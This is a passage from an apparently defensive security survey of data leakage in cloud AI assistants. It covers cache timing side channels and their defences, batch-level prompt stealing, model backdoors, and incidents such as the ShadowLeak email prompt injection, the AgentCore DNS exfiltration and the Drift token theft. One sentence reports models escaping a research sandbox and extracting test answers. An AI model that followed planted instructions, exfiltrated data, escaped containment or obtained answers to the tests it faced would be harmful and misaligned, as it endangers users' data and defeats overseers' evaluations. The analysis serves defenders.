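The most direct defence is a separate cache for each tenant. A provider can do this without dividing up the memory. It adds a secret value, called a salt, to the input of the first label, so that h_0 = H(salt, tokens of block 0). Because every later label depends on the first, the labels of two tenants with different salts never match, even when the tenants send identical text. vLLM offers this as an option.

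Researchers disagree about how much separating users' caches slows responses. Gu and colleagues expect little slowdown because unrelated users rarely send the same long text. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that separation increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 38.9%, with a greater increase for the larger model. The effect depends on the prompts, and in three public collections that Chu and colleagues examined, the rate of reuse between different users ranged from 9% to 63%. A company whose application puts the same long instructions before every question loses little speed when its provider separates organisations, because all of its requests still share one cache. It loses more if it gives each of its own customers a separate salt.

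Researchers have proposed several ways to keep some cache sharing. SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, treats every new cache block as private until software has checked it for sensitive content. Simple rules check for items such as email addresses and phone numbers, a small language model checks for less obvious ones, and a larger model classifies the doubtful cases. These checks run in the background, so they don't delay the answer. SafeKV also makes a block private again if it detects a suspicious pattern of reuse, but that is too late to stop an attacker who needed only one guess.

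CachePrune (2026) also shares only content it classifies as harmless. In its strictest setting, it shares the application's fixed instructions and documents that the assistant retrieves. But the choice of document can reveal what a user asked about. A stranger who finds a page about bankruptcy law in the cache, for example, learns that somebody asked about the subject.

CacheSolidarity, by Doudali and three co-authors (2026), records which tenant created each block. The first time another tenant matches a block, the server reuses it as usual but marks it, and cuts later matches short. This obstructs an attacker who extends a guess step by step, but the first match can still reveal information. Sun and Xiao found that the marks also leak information, because a victim's request changes how much of a later guess will match. They tested the published code with the protection always on, after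 fixing a bug that left old marks on reused memory and blocked harmless sharing at random.

Addagada's KVGov computes a salt for each tenant from a secret key. A second version adds the salt only where prompts begin to differ, so tenants can still share the cache for a common opening. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation, where it reduced the success rate of three attacks from 100% to zero. Addagada acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works, so the case for KVGov depends on the reasoning behind salting. That reasoning doesn't apply to semantic caches, which match prompts by similarity and need a separate search index for each tenant.

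| Defence | What tenants can still learn about each other | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Nothing from cache hits | First token 2.3–8.9% later with a 13-billion-parameter model, 8.3–38.9% later with a 70-billion one |
| SafeKV | Whether someone sent text that the checks passed, rightly or wrongly | Cuts the added delay by up to 41% and handles up to 2.66 times as many requests, compared with separate caches |
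| CachePrune | Whether someone used a shared instruction or document | Loses reuse between tenants for everything it judges sensitive |
| CacheSolidarity | Whether someone sent a text, from the first match or from the marks | Keeps the first match between tenants but loses part of later ones |
| KVGov, salt at the start | Nothing from cache hits | About 1.3 microseconds to compute the salt, plus the same lost reuse as separate caches |
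| KVGov, salt after the shared opening | Whether someone used the shared opening | Keeps an estimated 93% of the benefit with a 2,000-token opening and 63% with a 1,500-token one |

Each team used its own models and prompts, so the speed figures can't be used to rank the systems. Their protection is easier to compare, because only full separation removes the signal completely.

### Why a provider can't simply hide the hits

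Gu and colleagues suggested that a provider could instead share the cache with everyone but delay fast answers so they take as long as slow ones. Users would gain no speed, but the provider would still save GPU time. In November 2026, Sun and Xiao showed that the saved GPU time reveals cache hits.

Serving programs process waiting requests in steps. In each step, the GPU takes requests in order, up to a fixed number of tokens, and it starts the next step immediately if any are still waiting. A request that matches the cache uses fewer of those tokens, so the GPU reaches the requests behind it earlier. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, a 1,024-token match made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

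An attacker can therefore send a guess together with some unrelated requests, which Sun and Xiao call listeners, and watch only the listeners, so the attack works even if the provider completely hides the reply to the guess. Suppose a step holds 2,048 tokens. The attacker chooses lengths so that the guess and the first listener exactly fill one step if the guess is in the cache. If it isn't, the extra work pushes the end of the listener into the next step. In Sun and Xiao's test, the listener's answer arrived after about 153 milliseconds if the guess was cached and 304 to 309 if it wasn't, even with a match of only 16 tokens.

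On a busier server, the attacker places groups of listeners before and after the guess and counts how many steps the listeners take. Sun and Xiao replayed a public record of real Azure traffic on their own server. They scored the attack by its "advantage", the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of giving that answer when it isn't. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1. One guess scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more when the server was at up to half its capacity.

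This agrees with Abu Bakar's finding and extends it. For a text of 1,024 tokens at a quarter or half of capacity, timing the guess itself scored between −0.03 and 0.19, so load had hidden that signal. The listeners could still detect it, although their score fell to between 0.66 and 0.98 at three-quarters of capacity, mainly because the server had deleted the victim's text to free memory.

Random delays help only if they are very long. Reducing the score to 0.1 on an idle server required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, depending on the length of the match and how the attacker arranged the listeners. Addagada considered random noise of about 20 milliseconds, which left the score above 0.98 under load.

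Sun and Xiao also proved a limit that applies to any defence. If the provider allows an attacker an advantage of at most ε, and k other accounts have sent a text, then a tenant gains at most R × k × ε on average from their use of it, where R is the range of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcome is waiting time, requests time out after 10 seconds, and ε is 0.01. If one other account has sent the text, sharing can save a tenant at most 10 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.1 seconds on average. If 50 accounts have sent it, the limit is 5 seconds, which is hardly a restriction. The limit is therefore tightest for text that few people use, which is also the text most likely to be private.

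If ε is zero, tenants gain nothing from each other's prompts. The provider can still save some computing by simulating a server that shares nothing, and releasing each answer when that server would have. But it never knows exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a safety margin to each step, and these margins accumulate whether or not any prompts match. Sun and Xiao instead recommend a separate salt for each group that needs protection from the others. A reseller that knows its clients would pass that information to the provider.

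The attack can confirm a text that the attacker already has, but it can't reconstruct an unknown one. On a server in use, one reading takes a burst of 20 to 176 requests and works only if few requests from other customers arrive during the burst. The researchers saw one false alarm in 782 trials. At that rate, a search through 10,000 candidate texts would produce about 13 false alarms for a single true match. The researchers ran all the tests on their own servers, and the attack would not work between customers whose provider already keeps their caches separate.

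### Requests in the same batch

Servers also process requests from different users together in batches to use GPUs more efficiently. In most language models, the calculations for one request don't use the contents of others in the batch. Two lines of research have examined exceptions that don't rely on uncleared GPU memory or the kind of mix-up that sent ChatGPT replies to the wrong users.

The first exception is a mixture-of-experts model that uses expert-choice routing. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. With expert-choice routing, each expert picks up to a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch to process. One user's token can therefore displace another user's token and change the other user's output.

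*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that used this to recover a victim's prompt. The attacker filled the batch so that an expert had almost no room left, and included a guess at the victim's next token. If the guess was right, the two tokens tied for the expert's last place, and the way the software broke the tie left a trace in the attacker's output. The attack took about 100 queries per token on a two-layer version of Mixtral.

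Sun and Xiao's attack requires full knowledge of the model and control over the victim's batch, and an ordinary customer of a commercial assistant has neither. The model must also use expert-choice routing, whereas the standard Mixtral lets each token choose its experts. The attack did not expose any real tenant's prompt, but it shows designers the risk of letting requests compete with each other.

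In the second case, the attacker alters the model before anyone uses it. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates hidden operations, added to a model's structure, that copy data from one request in a batch to another. An attacker whose request shares a batch with a victim's can read the victim's prompt and answer, or replace the answer.

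Here the attacker must change the structure of the model the server runs, but doesn't need to break into the server. Changing only the model's learned weights would not be enough. Someone inside the company could make the change, or someone could publish an altered model that a hosting service then offers to its customers. A company that builds and checks its own models is therefore less exposed than one that runs models from strangers.

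Küchler and colleagues also developed a check that follows how data moves through a model and proves whether requests in a batch can affect each other. They applied it to models on Hugging Face and found more than 200 that unintentionally allowed some leakage. These models round their numbers to save memory, and they set the rounding scale using the whole batch, so each user's data slightly affected everyone else's results. Setting the scale separately for each request avoids this.

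## What data a compromised session can reach

If an attacker steers someone's session, for example with a planted instruction, the harm depends on the session's reach, which is everything the session can read or change with its files, credentials and connections. Reach is easy to underestimate because several people grant access at different times. A user may upload a file today to an assistant that she connected to her email last spring, and a developer she has never met may have chosen its cloud permissions.

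### Six layers of access

| Layer | Who grants access | Does the access end with the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files and generated output | The user, by uploading files or asking for output | Usually in the sandbox, but copies can stay in the conversation or a project |
| Conversation history, saved memory and hidden instructions | The user, through the product's settings, for history and memory; the provider or the assistant's builder for hidden instructions | No, later sessions can load them again |
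| Credentials in the sandbox | The provider, or the developer who set up the sandbox | Only if they expire or someone cancels them |
| Connected email, files, chat and code | The user, sometimes after an administrator has allowed the connector | No, it lasts until someone disconnects the account or the permission expires |
| Cloud roles | The developer or administrator of the cloud account | No, the next session gets the same role |
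| The provider's internal services | The provider, sometimes by mistake | No, the next session can usually reach them too |

The last column describes what the session itself can access. An attacker who has copied a file keeps the copy no matter what the provider later deletes, and a copied credential often works from the attacker's own computer until it expires.

How much of earlier conversations a compromised session can reach varies by product. The model can use them only if it has a tool that searches them or a memory that summarises them. The assistant's hidden instructions seldom contain personal data, but they may describe its tools, which helps an attacker decide what to ask for.

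The model and the code it runs also differ in what they can reach. Code can open the files in its container and use any credentials there, but it normally can't open the user's mailbox, because the mail connector runs outside the sandbox. The model can call the connector and run code, so an attacker who controls the model has both kinds of access. To reach the mailbox, an attacker who controls only the code must get the model to follow instructions in the code's output, as the ChatMate attack did with Microsoft's Copilot.

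### Why the attacker needs no password

When a user connects a Gmail account to an assistant, she signs in to Google and approves a list of permissions. Google then gives the assistant's provider an access token, a string of characters that represents her approval. Access tokens usually expire quickly, so Google can also issue a refresh token, which the provider exchanges for a new access token without asking her again. This system is called OAuth, and most connectors use it or something similar.

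Each time the assistant fetches an email, it presents an access token, and Google checks that the token is valid and covers the request. Google can't check whether the user or an attacker wrote the text that led the model to make the request, so it treats both cases the same way. The user's password and any second login step don't prevent this, because they protect only the sign-in, which the user has already completed.

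The assistant's token covers far more than the task requires. A user may want one sales figure from one email, but the assistant has permission to read the whole mailbox, so anyone who can steer the assistant can read it too.

### One employee under two permission settings

Suppose the employee who asked for a sales chart has connected her work email, the company's file storage and its team chat. Under the broad setting, she has accepted all the access the connectors offer. Under the narrow setting, an administrator has limited that access to her sales work. The numbers are invented.

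| Connector | Readable under the broad setting | Readable under the narrow setting |
|---|---|---|
| Email | All 40,000 messages, including payslips and letters from a lawyer | 600 messages with the label "Sales" |
| File storage | All 3,000 files she can open, of which colleagues shared 2,200 with her | 40 files in one folder |
| Team chat | All public channels, her 12 private channels and her direct messages | One sales channel |
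| Changes the assistant can make | Send email, edit and share files, post messages | None |

An attacker who steers her session can read 43,000 emails and files under the broad setting and 640 under the narrow one. Much of the difference is other people's data. The colleagues who shared 2,200 files with her never connected anything to an assistant, and they may not know that she did. Neither setting exposes data she couldn't open herself, such as a colleague's mailbox.

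The broad setting can also expose accounts she never connected. Many websites let people reset a password by email, so someone who can read her new messages could take over her accounts on those sites.

The narrow setting also makes it harder to plant an instruction, because a hostile email without the "Sales" label never reaches the model. But if the company's mail system adds that label to every message containing the word "order", an outsider can easily get a hostile email to the model by including that word.

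Such narrow settings are not always available. An email service may offer permission only for a whole mailbox, so the connector has to apply the limit itself. This stops a planted instruction from reaching the rest of the mailbox, but someone who steals the token can bypass the connector and read all 40,000 messages.

### ShadowLeak and the connected mailbox

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent spends between five and 30 minutes reading web pages, files and connected accounts before it writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how one email could turn this into a leak:

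1. The attacker sends the victim an email with instructions hidden in its formatting.
2. The victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee.
3. The agent reads the attacker's email along with a genuine message from the personnel department.
4. It takes the employee's name and address from the genuine message and opens a web address that includes them.
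5. The attacker owns the server at that address and reads the details from the request.

The victim did not have to open the email or click a link. Early versions of the attack failed because the agent classified the request as malicious or refused to send personal details to the address. The final version worked every time in repeated tests. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter advisory for companies, reports that a simpler version worked about half the time.

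The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen it on its own network. The researchers also found no restriction on which web addresses the agent could open. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The attack sent one user's data to an outside server but did not access another user's session or account.

Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail, but argues that any connector that supplies text to the agent carries the same risk, including those for cloud drives, calendars, Microsoft Teams and GitHub. This is plausible because strangers can often put text into those services too, for example in a shared document or a calendar invitation.

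The leak required access to both the mailbox and the web, so a user could have prevented it by leaving either one switched off. Radware's advisory calls the flaw impossible to prevent, which is too strong.

### Cloud roles in Amazon's code interpreter

A connector has the same permissions as the person who connected it. Developers choose a cloud role's permissions, which may be broader than those of anyone using the assistant.

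Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a code interpreter as part of Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building AI assistants. Every session runs in its own microVM. The company building the assistant can attach an execution role, a set of permissions in its AWS account, so the code can fetch data from services such as S3, Amazon's file storage. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code in the microVM can read the role's temporary credentials. The code gets them from a metadata service, an internal address that gives a virtual machine information about itself.

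The company also chooses one of three network modes. Public mode gives the code internet access, and VPC mode connects it to a private network that the company controls. AWS originally advertised the third, Sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access." The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in Sandbox mode could still look up any public domain name, which opened the same two-way path to an attacker as ChatGPT's DNS leak.

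BeyondTrust's researchers demonstrated the attack on an assistant in their own AWS account. They planted instructions in a spreadsheet, which led the model to write code that contacted their server. They could then type commands and see the results through the name lookups. They used the interpreter's role to list the account's S3 storage and read three test files containing invented customer records, access keys and revenue figures.

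How much a real attacker could have read depended on the interpreter's role. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in AWS's starter toolkit allowed the interpreter to read every file in the account's S3 storage, use all its DynamoDB databases and retrieve every password and key stored in Secrets Manager. Some open-source examples used the same role. Developers could also give the interpreter too much access by reusing a role they had made for another part of AgentCore.

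The flaw let data out of the sandbox, but it did not give one AWS customer access to another's account. That limit is less reassuring for a software company that keeps all its clients' files in one AWS account. If the role grants access to all those files, a session working for one client can read another client's documents.

AWS advises companies to give the role no more privileges than the people who can use the interpreter have. Otherwise, a visitor to a public chatbot who has no right to see the company's revenue figures may be able to get them by asking the chatbot to run code. The visitor wouldn't need the DNS flaw, because the chatbot could include the figures in its answer.

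### AWS's response

BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025. AWS reproduced it and released a fix on 1 November, but had withdrawn the fix by 17 November "due to other factors". On 23 December, AWS told the researchers it would change its documentation instead. AWS rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10.

AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode needed name lookups to reach S3. AWS's developer documentation page *Resource management* now describes the mode as having "limited external network access".

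The code needs to look up S3's address, but a filter that allowed only approved names would have kept S3 working without letting the code look up an attacker's address. AWS blocked the leak on 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings, so the open lookups were evidently not essential to the product. Gebala, a cloud engineer who tested the service after the disclosure, found that outside lookups no longer worked in Sandbox mode, but that customers using VPC mode still had to set up a DNS firewall themselves.

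AWS's compliance tools are stricter than its statement. *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* describes an automatic check that marks an interpreter as non-compliant if it uses Public or Sandbox mode.

### What the default roles exposed

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same DNS flaw and reported it in November 2025. It says companies often gave powerful roles to interpreters in Sandbox mode because they trusted the isolation, but it gives no figures.

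The team also found a link in the microVM that let code write to storage in an internal AWS account. AWS uses the link to collect logs and said this was expected. The link allowed uploads to only one location, so a session could use it to reach an internal service but not other customers' data.

In a second post, Unit 42 examined the default roles that the starter toolkit created for whole agents, meaning assistants that carry out tasks with tools. An agent with such a role could read the saved memory of any other agent in the same AWS account if it knew that memory's ID. The role also let it download the other agents' software, where the researchers found the ID. The agent could then read another agent's conversations with users or alter its memory. It could also run code in any of the account's interpreters and so use their roles, which might reach data that its own role did not.

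This access crossed from one agent to another within a single customer's account. AWS told Unit 42 that the default roles "should never be used in a production system," and now warns in its documentation that the permissions its command-line tool creates are for development and testing. The warning helps developers who read it, but a prototype's role can easily stay in place when the prototype becomes a product.

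Blocking the DNS leak closed one way out for the data, but code running in the interpreter could still read everything these roles allowed. A company may also struggle to find out afterwards what an attacker did. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, AWS's audit log records by default when an interpreter is created, but not the sessions that run code in it. To see the code, the company has to set up a separate log in advance.

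### Copilot Studio and the provider's own credentials

Credentials from a metadata service had already exposed a provider's internal systems in 2024. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build assistants, which could make requests to websites. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how the security company's researchers redirected such a request to an internal Microsoft address that Copilot Studio's server could contact but an outsider could not. Security engineers call this flaw server-side request forgery.

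The researchers reached the metadata service this way, and through it an internal Cosmos DB database containing information about how Copilot Studio worked. The credentials belonged to Microsoft's service, not to a user, so user permissions did not limit what the researchers could open. According to KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Discovers Critical Vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot Studio*, customers shared this infrastructure. Tenable described the potential impact as cross-tenant, but did not report reading another customer's data. Microsoft announced on 6 August 2024 that it had fully mitigated the flaw, SecurityWeek reported.

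This attack is harder if the metadata service requires callers to obtain a session token first, because that takes a type of request that a redirected server usually can't send. Unit 42 found that AgentCore did not require a token in 2025, at least for the component that runs an agent's main program. AWS made the token compulsory for newly deployed agents in February 2026. The token requirement doesn't protect a code interpreter, because code running there can request the token itself.

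### The Salesloft Drift theft

In the largest of these cases, the attackers didn't need to steer a session. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep client records.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google's account of the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the intruders used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of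 more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

This was a real theft across tenants, unlike the demonstrations by Radware, BeyondTrust and Tenable. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said one stolen Salesloft token gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Salesforce had no flaw, and its servers returned the records covered by the valid tokens they received.

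The thieves searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support requests, so a thief with a token for customer records could also reach a company's cloud systems, even though nobody had given Drift access to them.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two services but did not tell them that the tokens had been stolen, as Krebs on Security (2025) noted. Google issued a public warning on 26 August. Two days later, it added that the thieves had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

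Even a customer with fully isolated chat sessions could have lost its data, because the tokens worked even when no one was using Drift, and closing a chat window did not cancel them.

### How far credentials can be limited

The safest option is to give the session no credentials. BeyondTrust notes that a company can create an AWS code interpreter without a role, so code running in it has no AWS credentials to steal. This suits an interpreter that only draws charts from uploaded spreadsheets, but not one that has to fetch the spreadsheets from S3.

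If the session does need access, the provider can keep the credential outside the sandbox, as Vercel and Cloudflare allow. This prevents an attacker from using the credential elsewhere or after the session ends. The attacker can still misuse the connection during the session by planting an instruction, as in ShadowLeak, where the attacker never needed the Gmail token. The provider also has to store the credential, and Drift shows how valuable a store of hundreds of customers' tokens can become.

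Narrow session tokens limit what an attacker can reach and for how long. In Claude Cowork, the virtual machine's session token has fewer permissions than the user's credentials, and Anthropic can cancel it separately. A short lifetime helps less if the token has broad permissions. AWS's *Resource and session management* gives a default session length of 15 minutes for its code interpreter, which is long enough to copy a list of passwords.

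AWS recommends checking records of which permissions an agent has used and removing those it hasn't. Past use is an imperfect guide to what an agent needs, since one that prepares annual accounts may need some files only once a year. AWS also suggests setting a maximum that later changes to the agent's permissions can't exceed.

Read-only access prevents an attacker from deleting files or sending email in the victim's name. Anthropic says that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change it. But an attacker can still steal any data the agent can read if there is a way to send it out. Even opening a web page can do this, as in ShadowLeak, where the page's address contained the stolen details. Radware therefore recommends separate permissions and accounts for reading and for acting. This works only if the company counts web browsing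 as an action whenever the agent can also see private data.

### What user approval adds

A provider can also ask for the user's approval before the assistant does something risky. Users of Claude Code, a programming tool, approved about 93% of such requests, but those requests often concern commands that only a developer would understand. The figure may not apply to someone deciding whether an assistant can open their email.

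The 93% acceptance rate also doesn't measure how often users approve attacks. If 10 of 1,000 prompts come from an attack and users refuse 70 prompts, the rate is 93% whether those 70 include all of the attack prompts or none of them. Users paid less attention as the prompts multiplied, which is better evidence against relying on their approval.

Anthropic responded by putting Claude Code in a sandbox that allows routine work without approval, which reduced approval prompts by 84%. It also built an automatic mode in which a model approves or blocks actions. This mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox rather than in place of one.

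Asking the user for approval works best when the request is unexpected, as a request to open Gmail would have been in Check Point's demonstration with two ChatGPT accounts. The ShadowLeak victim had asked the agent to read her email, so she would naturally have approved a request to open it. A useful prompt would have had to appear later, when the agent was about to open the attacker's web address, and show her which details the address contained.

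Approval prompts could not have helped Drift's customers, because the thieves used the tokens directly, without going through an assistant. AWS also doesn't ask the person chatting with an assistant for approval before code uses the company's cloud role. In both cases, only the people who granted the access in advance could have limited it.

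## Describing the attack surface of the whole system

The system's attack surface includes every point and path through which an attacker can put data in or take data out. A session's reach, by contrast, shows what an attacker gains by taking over one conversation. Providers need a description of the attack surface to decide what to fix first, and customers need one to compare assistants. A list of known vulnerabilities leaves out much of a cloud assistant's exposure, though many organisations start from one because such lists are public and easy to count.

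### Cloud flaws without a number

Security teams identify publicly known flaws by CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, such as CVE-2026-31431 for Copy Fail. Numbering authorities, many of them the makers of the affected products, assign these numbers. The system suits software that customers install, because customers need to know when to update it. When a flaw is in a cloud service, the provider fixes its own servers and customers usually don't need to do anything.

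An older rule, INC3, excluded flaws outside customers' control from the CVE catalogue's official scope, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, explained when it sought views on changing the rule. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, no longer contain that exclusion. A numbering authority may not refuse a flaw a CVE number solely because it is in a cloud service or an AI system, and it should disclose and assign a number to any flaw that could cause significant harm. But it must not assign a number to a flaw that nobody plans to disclose, and it should not assign one to a flaw in a product that was never available to the public. The rules recommend disclosure but do not require it, so a provider can quietly fix an internal service without breaking a binding rule.

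Cloud providers still don't comprehensively disclose flaws that require no action from customers, according to the Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft introduced CVE numbers for cloud services. Google made a similar change that year, but both companies promised the numbers only for critical flaws. In May 2026, Microsoft published a series of notices about such flaws, including one with the maximum severity score of 10, Security Point Break (2026) reports. The Atlantic Council objects that letting companies decide for themselves which flaws are critical distorts the public data.

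Companies and researchers can also disagree about whether a flaw exists. Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability* describes a report that Justin O'Leary sent to Microsoft in March 2026. O'Leary said that a user with a minor backup role could take control of a whole Kubernetes cluster. This would give the user more power within one customer's system, but not access to another customer's. Microsoft rejected the report in April and did not assign a vulnerability number, but O'Leary says the company later changed the product's behaviour.

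The US government keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which held 1,551 entries in March 2026. The catalogue can include only flaws that have been assigned a number, so it omits unnumbered cloud flaws even when attackers have used them.

Copy Fail and the host flaw behind ChatMate both have CVE numbers, and customers had to update the affected software themselves. According to Security Arsenal, a security company's blog, no CVE number was assigned to the covert channel through ChatGPT's package repository. OpenAI retired the repository, so its customers had nothing to install.

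### One score for each flaw

A numbered flaw usually also receives a severity score from 0 to 10, which describes that one flaw in one product. The rater considers how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and how much it harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

Assessing one component by itself can miss risks in the whole system. One example is a flaw in Artifactory, the software behind ChatGPT's package repository. The CVE Program's *Potential unauthorized modification of Artifactory internal metadata* (2026) describes how a user with limited access could write to restricted metadata (information about stored packages). JFrog, which makes Artifactory, scored the flaw at 7.1 and stated that "confidentiality is not affected." This is reasonable for the repository by itself, because writing metadata doesn't reveal anybody's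 files. In ChatGPT, however, private email left a victim's session through metadata attached to a package. That channel relied on permissions the containers' account already had, and JFrog does not connect the flaw to it.

Under the standard scoring formula, a vulnerability's severity depends heavily on the surrounding system. If the rater changes only the confidentiality rating, from none to high, the score rises from 7.1 to 8.3. If the rater also judges that the harm spreads beyond the repository, it rises to 9.9. JFrog can't know what each customer connects to Artifactory. Customers can adjust the score for their own systems, but only after noticing the attack path.

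Several moderate flaws can also combine into a serious attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026) gives another Artifactory flaw a score of 8.8, below the 9.0 threshold for a critical flaw. ToolsLib (2026) reports that JFrog warned in its notes for version 7.161.15 that chaining several of the flaws fixed in that version could lead to a critical attack. The warning applied only where an administrator had allowed anonymous access, which is off by default. Under the CVE rules, each flaw that a company can fix independently should get its own number, so the chain itself has neither a number nor a score. ChatMate was also a chain of this kind.

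JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped an isolated research environment in July 2026 by chaining previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory. The models then entered Hugging Face's systems and extracted test answers. JFrog does not mention any ChatGPT customer's data.

Some leaks come from combining features that nobody would have listed as flaws in advance. Check Point's attack on ChatGPT combined the assistant's access to the victim's Gmail with one container's ability to label a package and another's ability to read the label. Users want the Gmail access, and writing and reading labels are ordinary functions of a package repository. Someone compiling a list afterwards might record the containers' excessive permission as one flaw, but readers could learn little from that entry about how many customers it exposed.

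### Counting ways in and out

Long before AI assistants existed, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* to count a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs or vulnerability reports. They described these opportunities in terms of an attacker's targets and what helps to reach them, the available channels and protocols, and the access rights in force. They intended the count for comparisons, such as whether a new version of a program is more exposed than the old one.

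Jeannette Wing and Pratyusa Manadhata later developed the idea into a measure. An analyst using it lists three kinds of resource:

- Entry and exit points are the program's functions that receive data from outside or send data out.
- Channels are the connections, such as network ports, through which outsiders reach those functions.
- Untrusted data items are stored records, such as files, through which an outsider can pass data to the system or get data from it.

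The analyst then divides the damage an attacker could do with each resource, d, by the effort needed to use it, e. The attack surface is a set of three totals:

(Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i))

Here m stands for entry and exit points, c for channels and i for untrusted data items. The totals stay separate because there is no obvious common unit for functions and files.

The analyst estimates damage (d) and effort (e) from properties of the system, not from observed attacks. A function's damage value depends on the privileges it runs with, so a function running as root gets a higher value than one running as an ordinary user. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. For channels and data items, the damage value depends on their type.

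Suppose a package repository has four functions, which download a package, read a label, write a label and delete a package. All run with the same privileges, which have a damage score of 3. Any container can use the first three, so their effort score is 1, while only an administrator can delete packages, so that function's effort score is 5. Dividing damage by effort for each function and adding the results gives a total for functions of 3 + 3 + 3 + 3/5 = 9.6. If the provider lets only administrators write labels, the total falls to 3 + 3 + 3/5 + 3/5 = 7.2. These scores are invented, and a total of 9.6 has no meaning by itself, but the drop shows that the change removed an opportunity for attack.

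### Estimating effort when the model takes instructions

The measure works best when access rights are fixed, such as when a user either has permission to delete a package or doesn't. A language model also acts on instructions in ordinary language, so any text it reads can be an entry point, and most of the attacker's effort goes into finding words that work.

The effort an attack takes can change abruptly. Radware needed several attempts to find an email that worked reliably for the ShadowLeak attack, but anyone who obtained that email could have reused it with almost no effort until OpenAI fixed the flaw. A change to the model can make an old attack fail or a new one succeed, even when no permissions have changed.

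An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts, as Claude's results on the Gray Swan benchmark showed. An attacker who can send only one email faces different odds from one who can practise on a free account. Analysts cannot assume that better training will eventually make attacks impossible. eSecurity Planet notes that OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved."

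The damage from an attack is just as hard to estimate as a single value, because the model chooses which tools to use and each user decides which accounts to connect. If the model follows a hostile instruction, it may do no harm to a user with no files or connectors, but may expose 40,000 of another user's emails. An analyst can deal with some of this uncertainty by assuming that hostile text succeeds whenever a stranger can get it in front of the model. Comparing two designs then depends on what the model can do next, which is easier to establish from its permissions and connections.

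### PEACH and separation between tenants

Manadhata and Wing's measure treats everyone outside the system alike, while PEACH, a framework from Wiz, focuses on whether one customer can reach another. According to *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications*, Wiz created the framework after researchers found critical flaws of this kind in several cloud services. Wiz's examples, ChaosDB, ExtraReplica, AttachMe and Hell's Keychain, could all have exposed other customers' data.

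A PEACH review starts with the interfaces that customers can use. For each one, the reviewer asks how complex it is and whether customers share it or have separate copies. Complexity matters because an interface that runs any program gives an attacker far more to work with than a form that accepts a date. A code interpreter is therefore near the top of the scale. The reviewer then identifies the boundaries behind the interface, such as containers or virtual machines, and judges their strength under the five headings that give PEACH its name:

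- Privileges: whether a tenant can read or write other tenants' data.
- Encryption: whether each tenant's data has its own key.
- Authentication: whether each tenant proves its identity to the service with credentials that no other tenant has.
- Connectivity: whether the network blocks connections between tenants by default.
- Hygiene: whether leftover passwords, logs or tools could help an intruder go further.

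A provider that finds a weak point can simplify the interface, strengthen the boundary or give each tenant a separate copy of the component. The remedy depends on the component as well as the risk, because duplicating a model server is much more expensive than duplicating a table of package labels.

PEACH predates most of today's assistants and doesn't address the risk that a model will follow instructions in an email. ShadowLeak never crossed the boundary between tenants, so hardening that boundary would not have stopped it.

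### Constraints on information flow in ChatGPT

In *A New Era in LLM Security*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how information moved within ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4. This is a different Wu from the one who presented PromptPeek. They divided the system into objects, such as the model, the sandbox, the web tools and the front end. They called processing within an object an action and a transfer between objects an interaction. A constraint is a rule that limits either, such as a ban on sending private data to a stranger's server.

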